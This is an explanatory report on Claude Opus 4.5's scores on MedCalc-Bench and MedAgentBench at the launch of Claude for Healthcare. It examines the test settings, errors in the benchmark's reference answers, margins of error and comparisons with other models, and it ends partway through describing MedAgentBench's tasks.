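# Claude Opus 4.5's medical benchmark results at the launch of Claude for Healthcare

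## What Anthropic announced and which results it cited

Claude for Healthcare is a set of tools that lets hospitals, insurers and health-technology companies use Claude, the AI model made by the US company Anthropic, for medical and administrative work. Anthropic launched it on 11 January 2026, as the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference was starting in San Francisco. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, attributed the timing to competition among the leading AI companies, since OpenAI had released its own health products only days earlier.

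To support the launch, Anthropic cited the results of Claude Opus 4.5, its newest model at the time, on two medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules used to compare AI models. Anthropic reported a score of 61.3% on MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient note and computes a clinical score or quantity. It reported 92.3% on MedAgentBench, a Stanford University benchmark where a model carries out short tasks in a simulated patient-record system. Anthropic also said that the model gave more correct answers than its predecessors on a set of honesty tests, but it gave no figure.

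### Tools around a general model

"These are not new models or even new products," said Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, in Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*. The additions were mostly connectors, which give Claude access to outside databases or services. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* (2026), lists three new ones for healthcare. One connects to the coverage database of the US agency that runs Medicare, which contains the national and local rules on what Medicare pays for. The others connect to ICD-10, the standard catalogue of codes for diagnoses and procedures, and to the national registry of healthcare providers. Organizations could also use an existing connector to PubMed, an index of more than 35 million biomedical papers.

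Anthropic also added two "agent skills", each of which equips Claude for one kind of job. One helps developers write software that uses FHIR, the standard format programs use to read and write health records. The other is a template for reviewing prior authorizations, the approvals an insurer must give before a patient can have certain treatments. Claude fetches the coverage rules, compares them with the patient's record, and proposes a decision with the supporting documents. A reviewer at the insurer then looks at the proposal. Anthropic left each organization to adapt the template to its own policies.

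The launch also made Claude "HIPAA-ready" for enterprise customers, meaning that a hospital or insurer can use it to process protected patient data while complying with HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy and data security. Separately, paying subscribers in the United States could link their own lab results and health records to Claude and ask questions about them. The announcement did not at first distinguish clearly between the two offerings, and on 7 February Anthropic edited the opening paragraph to clarify that the HIPAA-ready products were for providers and payers.

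The launch was still aimed mainly at professionals. *AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars* contrasts OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which was aimed at consumers, with Anthropic's tools, which mostly helped healthcare staff look up information and do paperwork.

The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, was a general one that Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* recommended it above all for coding, agents and operating a computer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists Opus 4.8 as Opus 5's predecessor, so the model in the launch chart is now several versions behind the one a hospital would get today.

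### The chart and its settings

The medical evidence in the announcement is one chart with a three-line caption, plus the sentence on honesty. According to the caption, Anthropic ran the Claude 4.5 models "with extended thinking (64k tokens) and native tool use", and also let them run Python code for MedCalc-Bench. Each of these settings affects how to interpret the scores.

Extended thinking is a Claude setting that lets the model write out its reasoning before it answers, up to a limit counted in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A limit of 64,000 tokens is about 48,000 English words and, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, equals the longest output the model can produce. At the list price given there, $25 per million output tokens, a question that used the whole limit would cost $1.60. Most questions would surely use far less, but a hospital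 that sets a lower limit to save time or money is using a different configuration from the one in the chart.

A language model becomes an agent when it works through a task in several steps by calling tools. A program that looks up a patient's latest potassium result, works out a dose and enters the order is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question about potassium levels is not. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* makes a similar distinction and adds that agents can do such work with minimal supervision. They would do it in the electronic health record (EHR), the software where a hospital or clinic keeps patient data and places orders. A language model that does arithmetic by predicting the next token often gets decimals slightly wrong, but one that writes and runs Python code avoids this problem.

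An agent also has a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control software around the model. The scaffold determines such things as how the model learns which tools exist, how many steps it may take, and what happens when it makes a malformed request. "Native tool use" presumably means that the models called tools through Claude's built-in interface. The caption gives no other details about the scaffold.

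It also doesn't give the number of attempts the models had at each task. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model completes on a single attempt, and that is the most natural way to read the chart's scores. The choice of measure makes a large difference in practice. In *PhysicianBench*, a more recent Stanford test of agents in health records by Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt, 57.4% at least once in three attempts, and only 28.0% on all three. The last figure matters most to anyone who plans to let an agent work on a patient's record unsupervised.

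### Where the two numbers come from

The announcement gave the 61.3% and 92.3% figures only in a chart, and early coverage mixed them up. On the day of the launch, *Anthropic's Claude heads deeper into healthcare with HIPAA-ready tools* (Buntz, 2026) reported 92.3% for medical calculations and 61.3% for complex agent tasks. Two days later, *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI* (Buntz, 2026) reversed the figures, reporting 92.3% for MedAgentBench and 61.3% for MedCalc-Bench.

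The later version is almost certainly right. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), an audit of the calculation test, lists Opus 4.5 at 61.3% with 64,000 tokens of thinking and Python, the settings in Anthropic's caption. Krohn-Grimberghe labels the figure a company evaluation and did not rerun it, so his table confirms which test the score belongs to, but not that the score is correct. The evidence for the 92.3% is weaker. It appears in Buntz's second article, in *Anthropic Launches HIPAA-Ready Claude Agents and Tools for Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a news post written with the help of ChatGPT, and in a syndicated piece with other errors. But the coverage agrees on the two numbers, so if 61.3% is the calculation score, 92.3% would be the MedAgentBench score. That score would also match 277 of the benchmark's 300 tasks. The figure is probably accurate,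 though second-hand.

The mix-up matters because it reverses the lesson. Buntz's first article worked out that a model with 92.3% on calculations gets about one in 13 wrong, and already thought this too many for dosing or risk scores. With the numbers the right way round, Opus 4.5 missed the benchmark's answer on nearly four calculations in ten, with Python at hand. (How many of those misses were really the model's fault is a separate matter, because some of the benchmark's own answers are wrong.)

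The coverage gives no reliable figures for the other models in the chart, and reports only that Opus 4.5 did much better than earlier Claude models. Anthropic presented the chart as proof of "a major forward step", but readers can't judge the size of that step without the earlier models' scores.

TokenRing's *Anthropic's New Specialized Healthcare Tiers* (2026), the syndicated piece, later reported results that are not in Anthropic's announcement. It credits Anthropic with 91% to 94% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It also reports a 40% cut in medical hallucinations and says that Anthropic fine-tuned Opus 4.5 on curated medical data. In the announcement, the chart's caption names MedCalc and MedAgentBench but no exam, and the sentence about honesty gives no percentage. The fine-tuning claim is also hard to reconcile with Kauderer-Abrams's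 remark that there were no new models. Buntz's second article mentions MedQA and puts recent models above 95%, but that is the reporter's comment on the field in general.

In its sentence on honesty, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 with extended thinking improved on earlier Claude models "in producing correct answers", and a footnote cites two pages of the model's system card, the technical document released with it. The announcement also has two charts on biology, one from Anthropic's internal life-science tests and the other from SpatialBench, a set of 146 problems by the company LatchBio. These charts are relevant to drug research but have little to do with hospitals.

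### The reason Anthropic gave for choosing these tests

Anthropic gave a reason for choosing the two benchmarks. It wrote that simulations of medical and scientific tasks, in which the model acts as an agent, best capture the model's progress, "since this correlates most closely to real-world usefulness".

A sensible argument for this is that if recent models all score above 95% on exam questions, their scores are too close together to distinguish the strong ones. Exams also leave out most of what a clinic would want an agent to do. Stanford HAI makes this case for MedAgentBench, noting that language models had done well on licensing questions but no benchmark tested whether they could order a medication in a messy clinical system.

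Anthropic gives no measurement of the correlation it claims between benchmark scores and usefulness. Showing one would require comparing several models' scores with some record of how useful each model had been to the people who worked with it, and Anthropic cites no study of that kind. The announcement does include a page of customer statements, from the hospital system Banner Health among others, but these praise Claude or the company without connecting anything to a test score. The claim is therefore best read as a statement of the company's belief, though it may well be true.

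MedAgentBench also fits the description better than MedCalc-Bench does. It simulates agent work in the ordinary sense, while in MedCalc-Bench the model gets one note and returns one answer, and the only tool Anthropic mentions for it is Python. Neither test involves checking a coverage policy, appealing a denied claim or sorting patients' messages, the uses that take up most of the announcement. Buntz raised a related objection at the time, that both benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks with verifiable answers, while much of medicine depends on judgment.

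### What the announcement left out

Anthropic's announcement does not say which version of MedCalc-Bench it used, which makes its tests hard to repeat. Krohn-Grimberghe warns that results on different versions are not directly comparable. He names the version for most entries in his table, but for Opus 4.5 he could say only that the result came from a company evaluation. The version can't be inferred from Opus 4.5's score of 61.3%, which could mean 642 correct answers out of 1,047 on the original test set or 674 out of 1,100 on the corrected one, MedCalc-Bench Verified.

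The prompts are missing too, which matters because a prompt can change a model's score. When Krohn-Grimberghe added each calculator's formula to the prompt, one mid-range model's accuracy rose by almost 30 percentage points.

The scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. In an example from outside medicine, Anthropic's release post for Opus 4.5 reports that the model scored 70.48% on a test of online research in a plain setup, and 85.30% with the company's tools for managing memory and context and for directing a team of subordinate agents. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) finds a similar effect in healthcare by comparing models in their ordinary scaffold with the same models in one designed for medical work. On 135 administrative tasks, Qwen3.7-Max rose from 25.2% to 48.1%. Gains elsewhere were much smaller, with Claude Sonnet 5 rising from 17.0% to 22.0% on the PhysicianBench tasks. Readers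 can't tell from the launch chart how much of Anthropic's 92.3% came from its scaffold, or whether a hospital's own software would do as well.

The number of runs behind the healthcare results is also unknown. In the release post, Anthropic stated that it had averaged its results over five independent trials, with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens and default settings otherwise. The healthcare results used the same thinking budget and may have shared the other settings, but Anthropic did not confirm this in the chart's caption.

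Finally, there is little to compare the scores with. The caption includes no models from other companies, so it doesn't help a hospital choose between Claude and a rival. There is no human score either, and Buntz noted that nobody had published an independent comparison with physicians on these benchmarks. Anthropic had given more context three months earlier. *Claude for Life Sciences*, its launch text of October 2025, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on a test about laboratory protocols, compared with 0.74 for the previous model and a human baseline of 0.79.

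The omissions limit what anyone can conclude from the two numbers, though this was a product announcement, not a scientific paper, and many companies disclose less than Anthropic did here.

### How precise a benchmark score is

Even a fully documented benchmark score depends partly on chance, because the benchmark's tasks are only a sample of the similar tasks its makers could have written. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score, and a standard formula estimates how different.

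Suppose a model has a probability p of completing a task of this kind. Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0. The variance of a single result is then p(1 − p), and the variance of the average over n independent tasks is p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true p. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which gives

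margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where in practice the measured score stands in for p. For MedAgentBench, p is 0.923 and n is 300, and the margin comes to 3.0 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to 95%. For MedCalc-Bench, with p at 0.613, the margin is also about 3 points, whichever of the two test sets Anthropic used. The calculation benchmark has more than three times as many questions, but scores near the middle of the scale vary more than scores near the top, and the two effects roughly cancel.

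When two models each have a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the difference between them is about 4.2 points, the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. If both models did the same tasks, comparing them task by task can detect smaller differences. The scaffold effect for Qwen3.7-Max is 23 points, well above its margin of error of about 11. The 5-point gain for Claude Sonnet 5, on only 100 tasks, could easily be chance.

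Repeating a test does not remove this kind of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues ran their benchmark three times and report a spread of 1.2 points around GPT-5.5's score of 46.3%, which measures how much the model's score varies on the same 100 tasks. The formula gives nearly 10 points for the same score because it also accounts for the chance that another 100 tasks would have been easier or harder.

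It can also give too small a margin because it assumes that the tasks are independent, and those in MedCalc-Bench are not. The 1,100 questions in the corrected version use only 55 calculators, an average of 20 questions each, so a model that has one formula wrong will tend to miss most of the questions that need it.

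## Medical calculation: how MedCalc-Bench works and what 61.3% means

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a language model can do the kind of arithmetic that doctors usually leave to a calculator. For example, a doctor estimates how well a patient's kidneys work before prescribing a drug that leaves the body through them, and may add up risk points before deciding whether to send a patient with chest pain home. In *MEDCALC-BENCH*, Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) built 1,047 test questions around 55 such calculators from the "popular" list on MDCalc, a website that many clinicians use. Each question comes with a patient note, and the model has to produce the answer itself, without multiple-choice options.

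Most of the notes come from a collection of more than 180,000 public patient descriptions, such as published case reports and exam vignettes. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to find notes that suited each calculator and GPT-4 to extract the input values, which medical professionals then checked and corrected. A script for each calculator used these values to compute the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. This process produced usable notes for only 34 of the 55 calculators. The researchers generated notes from templates for ten of the others, and clinicians wrote the notes for the remaining eleven.

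### From patient note to score

One question in the test set asks for the creatinine clearance of an 87-year-old man who came to hospital with a high fever, loss of appetite and liver trouble. Creatinine clearance is an estimate of how fast the kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the question and its reference answer.

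The first step is to choose the calculator, which is easy here because the question names the Cockcroft-Gault equation. This step can still go wrong when a calculator has several versions, because the model may use a different version from the one the benchmark uses.

Next, the model must find the right values in the note: male, 87 years old, 163 cm tall, 48 kg, with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL. The notes average about 530 words, and a long one may give several creatinine results from different days. Khandekar and colleagues told models to use the values from the first day of admission, but acknowledged that this day can be hard to identify when a note describes several visits.

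The model also has to remember the formula, which the question does not give:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight × sex factor / (72 × creatinine)

The sex factor is 1 for men and 0.85 for women. The question does include the rule for choosing a weight, which is to use an underweight patient's actual weight and an adjusted figure for heavier patients. This man's body mass index is 48/1.63², or about 18.1, which makes him underweight, so the model should use 48 kg.

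The arithmetic is then 53 × 48 / (72 × 1.4), which gives 25.2 mL/min. The benchmark accepts anything within 5% of its reference answer, in this case from 23.98 to 26.50. A model that used the man's ideal weight of about 60 kg but did everything else correctly would get roughly 31 and score nothing, because the benchmark gives no partial credit.

Cockcroft-Gault is one of the benchmark's 36 equation-based calculators. The 5% tolerance applies to 33 of them, and the other three, which deal with the dates and length of a pregnancy, require an exact match. For the remaining 19 calculators, which are rule-based, the model adds up points for a list of criteria, and the total must match exactly. The HEART score for chest pain, for example, gives one point to patients aged 45 to 64 and two to older patients, then adds points for other findings such as changes on the electrocardiogram.

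Answers to rule-based questions must match exactly, so a single wrong fact can make them wrong. The calculators that estimate a patient's risk need 11.5 facts on average, while the equations based on lab tests need 3.6. If a model got each fact right 97% of the time, and its mistakes were independent and never cancelled out, it would get about 90% of the lab questions right (0.97^3.6) but only 70% of the risk questions (0.97^11.5). About 36% of the original test questions are rule-based, so a model that reads notes quite well can still get a mediocre score.

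### What running Python removes from the difficulty

When Khandekar and colleagues published the benchmark in 2024, the best model they tested was GPT-4. It scored 20.8% when it had to answer immediately, 37.9% when it could reason step by step first, and 50.9% when it also saw a worked example for the same calculator. The researchers concluded that no model was reliable enough for clinical use. These scores are now dated, but the mistakes behind them help explain later ones.

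The researchers sorted the mistakes into types, counting only the first one in each answer. Without a worked example, GPT-4 got 62% of the questions wrong. It had the wrong formula or rule in 35% of all questions, extracted a wrong value in 19%, and made an arithmetic error in 8%. A worked example reduced the first two figures to 20% and 13%, but raised the arithmetic errors to 16%, presumably because more answers now got far enough to fail at the sum. (GPT-4 did the sorting itself, and was right in 89% of the 200 cases that the researchers checked.)

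Some of the arithmetic errors were basic. In one, GPT-4 wrote the correct formula for LDL cholesterol with the correct values, 215 − 10 − (385/5), but gave the answer as 142 instead of 128. A model that runs this expression in Python will not make that mistake. According to the table of published results that Krohn-Grimberghe compiled for his audit, GPT-4 scored 48.5% when it could run code and had no worked example, about 11 points higher than when it reasoned in words.

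Python does not help a model that has picked the wrong number from the note or forgotten the formula. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 at an outpatient visit in July 2016 and 2.0 when he reached the emergency department six days later. The model GLM-4.7 used the first value, but it should have used the second, because values should come from the patient's first emergency visit or hospital admission. Creatinine is in the formula's denominator, so the error doubled the estimate of the man's kidney function, and running code would have produced the same wrong answer.

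A model also has to use the tool sensibly. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), an open suite of 30 medical benchmarks, tested a range of models on MedCalc-Bench with and without a simple calculator and a restricted Python interpreter. With the tools, a few models, such as MiniMax M2, improved a lot, OpenAI's gpt-oss models barely changed, and some got worse. GLM-4.7 had 219 regressions, meaning questions it got right without tools and wrong with them. In nearly half of these, its final answer was in a format the grading program could not read. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had only 44 regressions, but in 13 of them the tool returned the correct value and the model submitted a different one. Each setting had a single run, so some of these reversals are due to chance.

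Subtracting a fixed number of points from a score therefore can't correct for the model's access to Python. But because Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.5 run code, arithmetic errors are unlikely to account for much of the 38.7% it missed. The more likely causes are wrong formulas, wrong values taken from the notes, and wrong reference answers.

### Errors in the reference answers

Ye and colleagues, a Stanford group that includes several physicians, tried to measure how many of the reference answers are wrong. They gave each of the 1,047 original questions to five independent copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and Python. Each copy received the note and the question but not the benchmark's answer, and could respond that the note lacked enough information. When at least four copies agreed, or three agreed and a fourth was close, the researchers recorded the result as a recomputed answer.

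This gave recomputed answers for 887 questions. For 220 of them, the recomputed answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and for another 66 the copies agreed that the question was unanswerable from the note. Together these are 27.3% of the full test set. The true share may be higher, because the 160 questions on which the copies disagreed are probably among the hardest.

Three physicians worked out the answers to 50 disputed questions themselves, because one AI model's disagreement with answers that an older model helped produce doesn't settle which are right. The recomputed answers matched the physicians' in 37 cases, and the original answers did in 10. The researchers had picked these questions from those with the largest disagreements, so the 10 out of 50 doesn't measure how often the original answers are right in general. The results do show that when the two answers differ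 greatly, the recomputed one is usually better, though only one physician looked at each question and physicians also make mistakes.

Some errors came from GPT-4 misreading the notes. In one case it seems to have recorded a hemoglobin value as albumin, a different blood protein, which gave an albumin level no living patient could have. Other questions made no clinical sense, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. The scoring scripts also had errors, including one that counted the same finding twice in the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness.

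In a March 2026 audit, Krohn-Grimberghe compared the code for all 55 calculators with its clinical sources and reported more than 20 errors. His table covers nine errors in formulas or logic, five bugs that affect how the code runs, three wrong thresholds and three rounding problems. In the formula for insulin resistance, the code multiplied where it should have divided. The factor for converting a fentanyl patch dose to its morphine equivalent was 0.13 instead of 2.4, about 18 times too small.

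At least one item on the list is an update rather than a mistake. Krohn-Grimberghe replaced MELD-Na, a score for the severity of liver disease, with its successor, MELD 3.0. A model that gave the older score when asked for MELD-Na would have answered correctly.

A bug in a script affects a model's score only if it changes a reference answer, and Krohn-Grimberghe names two bugs that did. In the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up a patient's long-term illnesses, the code misspelled a name as "liver_diease", so it never found the entry for liver disease and gave every patient who had it too few points. A similar mismatch of names removed the points for chronic illness from APACHE-II, a severity score used in intensive care. A model that calculated either score correctly for such a patient would have been marked wrong.

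### An example with the kidney equation

Another item on Krohn-Grimberghe's list is a wrong constant in the CKD-EPI equation of 2021. Doctors use this equation to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the volume of blood that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. The equation is

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (for women only)

where Scr is the patient's creatinine in mg/dL. The constant κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. The "min" and "max" terms make the equation behave differently on either side of κ. When creatinine is above κ, the first term equals 1 and drops out.

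For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.2, the correct eGFR is 142 × (1.2/0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^60, or about 69. The benchmark's code used 0.7, the constant for women, instead of 0.9, which gives about 51. Doctors generally treat an eGFR that stays below 60 for three months as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the error wrongly puts this man's result below that threshold.

If 51 were the reference answer, the benchmark would accept anything from about 49 to 54 and mark the correct answer of 69 as wrong. It would also mark the correct answer wrong for every other male patient. When a man's creatinine is above 0.9, the faulty constant makes the result 26% too low, because (0.7/0.9)^1.2 is 0.74. The error shrinks at lower creatinine levels but never falls below about 7%, which is still outside the tolerance.

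Krohn-Grimberghe lists the faulty constant among the code errors and writes that several of those errors reached the reference answers, but does not say whether this was one of them. Even if it was, the error in the kidney equation could change a model's total score by no more than about 2 percentage points, because Khandekar and colleagues aimed for at most 20 notes per calculator. The effect would be smaller if some of the patients are women.

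The benchmark's makers began publishing corrected versions in November 2025 and opened a separate repository, MedCalc-Bench Verified, in December. Ye and colleagues welcomed this but noted that the makers hadn't specified how they verified the new answers. Some errors remained in the Verified set. Krohn-Grimberghe examined 58 of its questions that two models had both failed and attributed 19 of the failures to the reference answer or the grading, ten of them to the APACHE-II mismatch.

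### The open-book experiment

More broadly, Krohn-Grimberghe argues that the benchmark would test the wrong thing even if all its answers were correct. He says no doctor memorizes the APACHE-II scoring table, so there is little reason to ask a model to. He therefore ran the test "open-book", adding the calculator's formula or scoring rules, its inputs and their units to the prompt.

He used two mid-range models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, partly because they were cheap. On the 1,100 questions of the Verified set, GLM-4.6V rose from 571 correct answers (51.9%) to 896 (81.5%). GLM-4.7, which he ran on a sample of 275 questions, rose from 36.0% to 85.5%. He then added detailed instructions on choosing the right hospital visit and setting out the calculation, but these made almost no further difference, with GLM-4.6V gaining half a point and GLM-4.7 losing a point and a half.

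To estimate how high a score could go, Krohn-Grimberghe gave the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with the formula and the instructions to a much stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking. It solved 140. Adding these to the 902 that GLM-4.6V had solved gives 1,042 out of 1,100, or 94.7%. He attributed 29 of the remaining 58 failures to the model and 19 to the benchmark, and called the other 10 ambiguous. Counting the last two groups as correct raises the figure to 97.4%.

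From these results, he attributes the benchmark's difficulty to three tasks. Recalling the formula accounts for about 30 percentage points, which is how much GLM-4.6V's score rose when the formula was provided. Arithmetic accounts for 5 to 13 points, and finding the right values in the note accounts for only 3 to 5. He considers only the last task close to clinical reasoning, and concludes that the benchmark mostly measures memory for formulas and precision with decimals.

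The ceiling estimate is the weakest part of this. GPT-5.2-Thinking was not run on the 902 questions that GLM-4.6V had solved, and Krohn-Grimberghe assumed that the stronger model would get them all right. If it had failed 5% of them, the lower figure would have been about 91% instead of 94.7%. When a second model retries the questions the first one missed, the combined score tends to be higher than either model could reach alone.

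### Does the benchmark mostly test memory?

There is fairly strong evidence that formulas are the largest single obstacle, at least for weaker models. Two years earlier, Khandekar and colleagues used a different method and similarly found that 57% of GPT-4's mistakes without a worked example came from a wrong formula or rule. The large gain for both Zhipu models and the tiny effect of further instructions also support this conclusion.

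But a better memory for formulas would not necessarily have produced the whole 30-point rise. The prompt's specifications were the benchmark's own code and comments, so they also showed which version of a formula the benchmark used. A model that recalls the 2009 kidney equation perfectly will still fail a question whose reference answer is based on the 2021 equation. The code also contained the errors described above, and a model that copies a faulty formula will match a faulty reference answer. Krohn-Grimberghe graded against his corrected code "where applicable", which may have limited this effect, but it's hard to tell by how much.

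The baseline is uncertain too. Both models had access to Python, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V used it without being told to, which would explain why it did so much better than its successor, GLM-4.7, before either was given a formula. If so, the 30 points may be a reasonable estimate of what the formula adds for a model that can already do the arithmetic. The same change added almost 50 points for GLM-4.7, however, so the split reflects the model as much as the benchmark.

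The estimate of 3 to 5 points lost to misreading the note looks too low. Krohn-Grimberghe reached it by attributing the gap between the mid-range models and GPT-5.2-Thinking to arithmetic, but a stronger model is surely better at reading too. He also reports that the mistakes GLM-4.6V still made when given the formula mostly involved both wrong values and imprecise arithmetic. Khandekar and colleagues attributed 19 points of GPT-4's errors to wrong values, or 13 with a worked example.

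Rule-based calculators also require judgment, as well as memory of the rules. Using the Wells criteria for a blood clot in the leg, for instance, involves judging whether another diagnosis is at least as likely. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 was given a worked example for each calculator but got only 27.5% on scores that grade the severity of an illness, against 77.5% on physical measurements such as heart intervals. The requirement for an exact match probably explains part of that gap, but GPT-4 also often misapplied the rules it had been given.

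The audit's author acknowledges most of its limits. He worked alone over four weekends, with AI models doing much of the code review, and did not run the full test on any leading model because of the cost. Ye and colleagues independently found faulty scoring code, which makes the list of bugs more credible. The argument about memory applies best to mid-range models that have to answer without looking anything up, and it is unclear how much of it applies to Opus 4.5 with a large thinking budget.

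The open-book result is good news for hospitals regardless, because a developer who builds a tool on Claude can easily put the right formula in the prompt or connect the model to a validated calculator. Krohn-Grimberghe recommends that the benchmark do the same, and that it grade the values a model extracts separately from the final answer. The current scoring can also be too generous, since a model can reach an acceptable number through incorrect steps. His table of results includes an evaluation that graded every step of the calculation, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under it.

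### How 61.3% compares with other results

Published scores on MedCalc-Bench range from almost zero to more than 80%, but they come from different versions of the test and very different setups. The table shows some of the main scores. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on training questions and receives a reward whenever its answer matches the reference answer.

| Source | Model and setup | Reference answers | Score |
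|---|---|---|---|
| Krohn-Grimberghe, citing MedHELM | Best models with direct prompting | Verified | 34.8% |
| Khandekar and colleagues | GPT-4 with a worked example | Original | 50.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and Python | Probably original | 61.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | Four leading models of February 2026 with web search and code | Original, 887 questions | 62.5–69.4% |
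| Ye and colleagues | Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | Recomputed, 887 questions | 71.4% |
| Krohn-Grimberghe, citing MedCalc-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 after reinforcement learning | Original | 74.0% |
| Krohn-Grimberghe | GLM-4.6V with the formula in the prompt | Verified, with some corrections | 81.5% |

Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's figures and concluded that Anthropic had probably calculated them using the original reference answers. If so, that changes how to interpret the 61.3% score.

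The original answer matches the recomputed one for 601 of the 887 questions that have a recomputed answer, so a model that always gave the recomputed answer would score only 67.8% against the original answers. The four leading models that Ye and colleagues ran in February 2026 scored from 62.5% to 69.4%, about as high as a model can get without reproducing the benchmark's mistakes. When the researchers graded the same outputs against the recomputed answers, the scores were 16 to 23 percentage points higher.

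The original version of MedCalc-Bench was thus close to saturation by early 2026. Strong models scored too near the top to be told apart, although the top was in the high sixties rather than near 100%. Opus 4.5's 61.3% is a few points below that. The comparison is only approximate, because Anthropic presumably used all 1,047 questions, including the 160 difficult ones that Ye and colleagues left out, and its caption mentions Python but no web search. Still, much of the 38.7% that Opus 4.5 missed probably reflects faults in the benchmark. If its score rose as much as the February models' scores did, it would be between 77% and 84%. It would still get roughly one in every four to six answers wrong, which is too many for anyone to rely on it without checking.

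The corrected scores also have a weakness, because Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of the recomputed answers. Other language models may share some of its tendencies, such as how it interprets an ambiguous rule, and a model that made the same mistake would be marked correct. The physicians' 50 answers provide only a small check on this.

Opus 4.5 scored 61.3% with Python and up to 64,000 tokens to think, probably on the original test set. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Krohn-Grimberghe lists at 34.8% on MedHELM, a Stanford suite of medical tests, answered a direct prompt on the Verified set. The 26-point gap combines the effects of the model, the tools and the test version, and there is no way to separate them. The same problem affects comparisons with Medmarks, where the models in the main runs averaged 43.9% without tools on 1,100 questions.

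The reinforcement-learning result of 74.0% is misleading in the other direction, since it seems to put an older model well ahead of Opus 4.5. That model had practiced on nearly 10,000 questions from the same source, with reference answers produced by the same process. Its score is higher than the 67.8% that consistently correct answers would earn, which suggests that the training taught it some of the benchmark's errors along with the formulas. (The two figures come from slightly different sets of questions, so this is an inference.)

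An experiment by Ye and colleagues shows how this can happen. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in the same way, except that one learned from the original answers and the other from recomputed ones. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, both copies agreed with the physicians 28% of the time before training. Afterward, the copy trained on the original answers agreed 38.4% of the time, and the copy trained on the recomputed answers 51.9%. Anyone who trains a model on the benchmark's original answers risks building their errors into the model.

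Not all gains from training are suspect. In *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on program-generated cases, with answers calculated directly from the formulas. None of the cases came from MedCalc-Bench, yet the model scored higher on that benchmark than every other model in the comparison. They also built a larger Chinese-language test with 709 calculation tasks, on which the best model without such training scored 31.1%. Most models without the training scored below 30% on both tests. These were 2025 models working without tools, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do with Python.

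The margin of error of about 3 points matters less than these differences in setup, but it is too wide to distinguish 61.3% from the lowest of the February results, 62.5%. The margin should be wider still when the score is used to measure medical calculation in general, because questions that share a calculator are not independent. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per calculator and ρ is the correlation between results on the same calculator. With 19 questions per calculator and a modest ρ of 0.2, the variance is 4.6 times as large and the margin grows to about 6 points.

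Newer models have replaced those that Ye and colleagues tested in February 2026. They have little room to improve when scored against the original reference answers, because some of those answers are wrong, and a better model is no more likely to match a wrong answer and may be less likely to. If a later model scored 75% against the original answers without special training, that would be a reason to check whether it had seen the test questions before.

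## Tasks in a simulated patient-record system: how MedAgentBench works

In MedCalc-Bench, the model gets everything it needs in one note, but in MedAgentBench it has to find the data itself in a simulated health record, and in some tasks it must also record a measurement or place an order. Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) presented MedAgentBench as the first benchmark to require this. In January 2025, the best of the twelve models they tested completed about 70% of the tasks. A year later, Anthropic reported 92.3% for Claude Opus 4.5.

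### The records and the tasks

The simulated hospital has 100 patients, all based on real Stanford cases. Jiang and colleagues picked them at random from people who had a sodium test in hospital on the morning of 13 November 2023. They gave the patients invented names and record numbers and shifted the dates. The records cover about five years and have 785,207 entries. Almost three quarters of these are lab results and vital signs, and the rest are procedures, diagnoses and medication orders. The records contain no doctors' notes, so an agent never has to interpret the kind of text that MedCalc-Bench uses.

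The records are stored on a server that uses FHIR, as most commercial record systems do. Jiang and colleagues chose FHIR so that developers could later move an agent from the test to a real hospital system.

Two internal medicine physicians wrote the 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories of 30. The tasks in a category share one template and differ mainly in the patient. In some, the agent only has to find information, such as a patient's record number or average blood glucose over the last 24 hours. In others, it has to record a blood pressure reading, refer a patient to an orthopedic surgeon, or order a new test if the last one is more than a year old.

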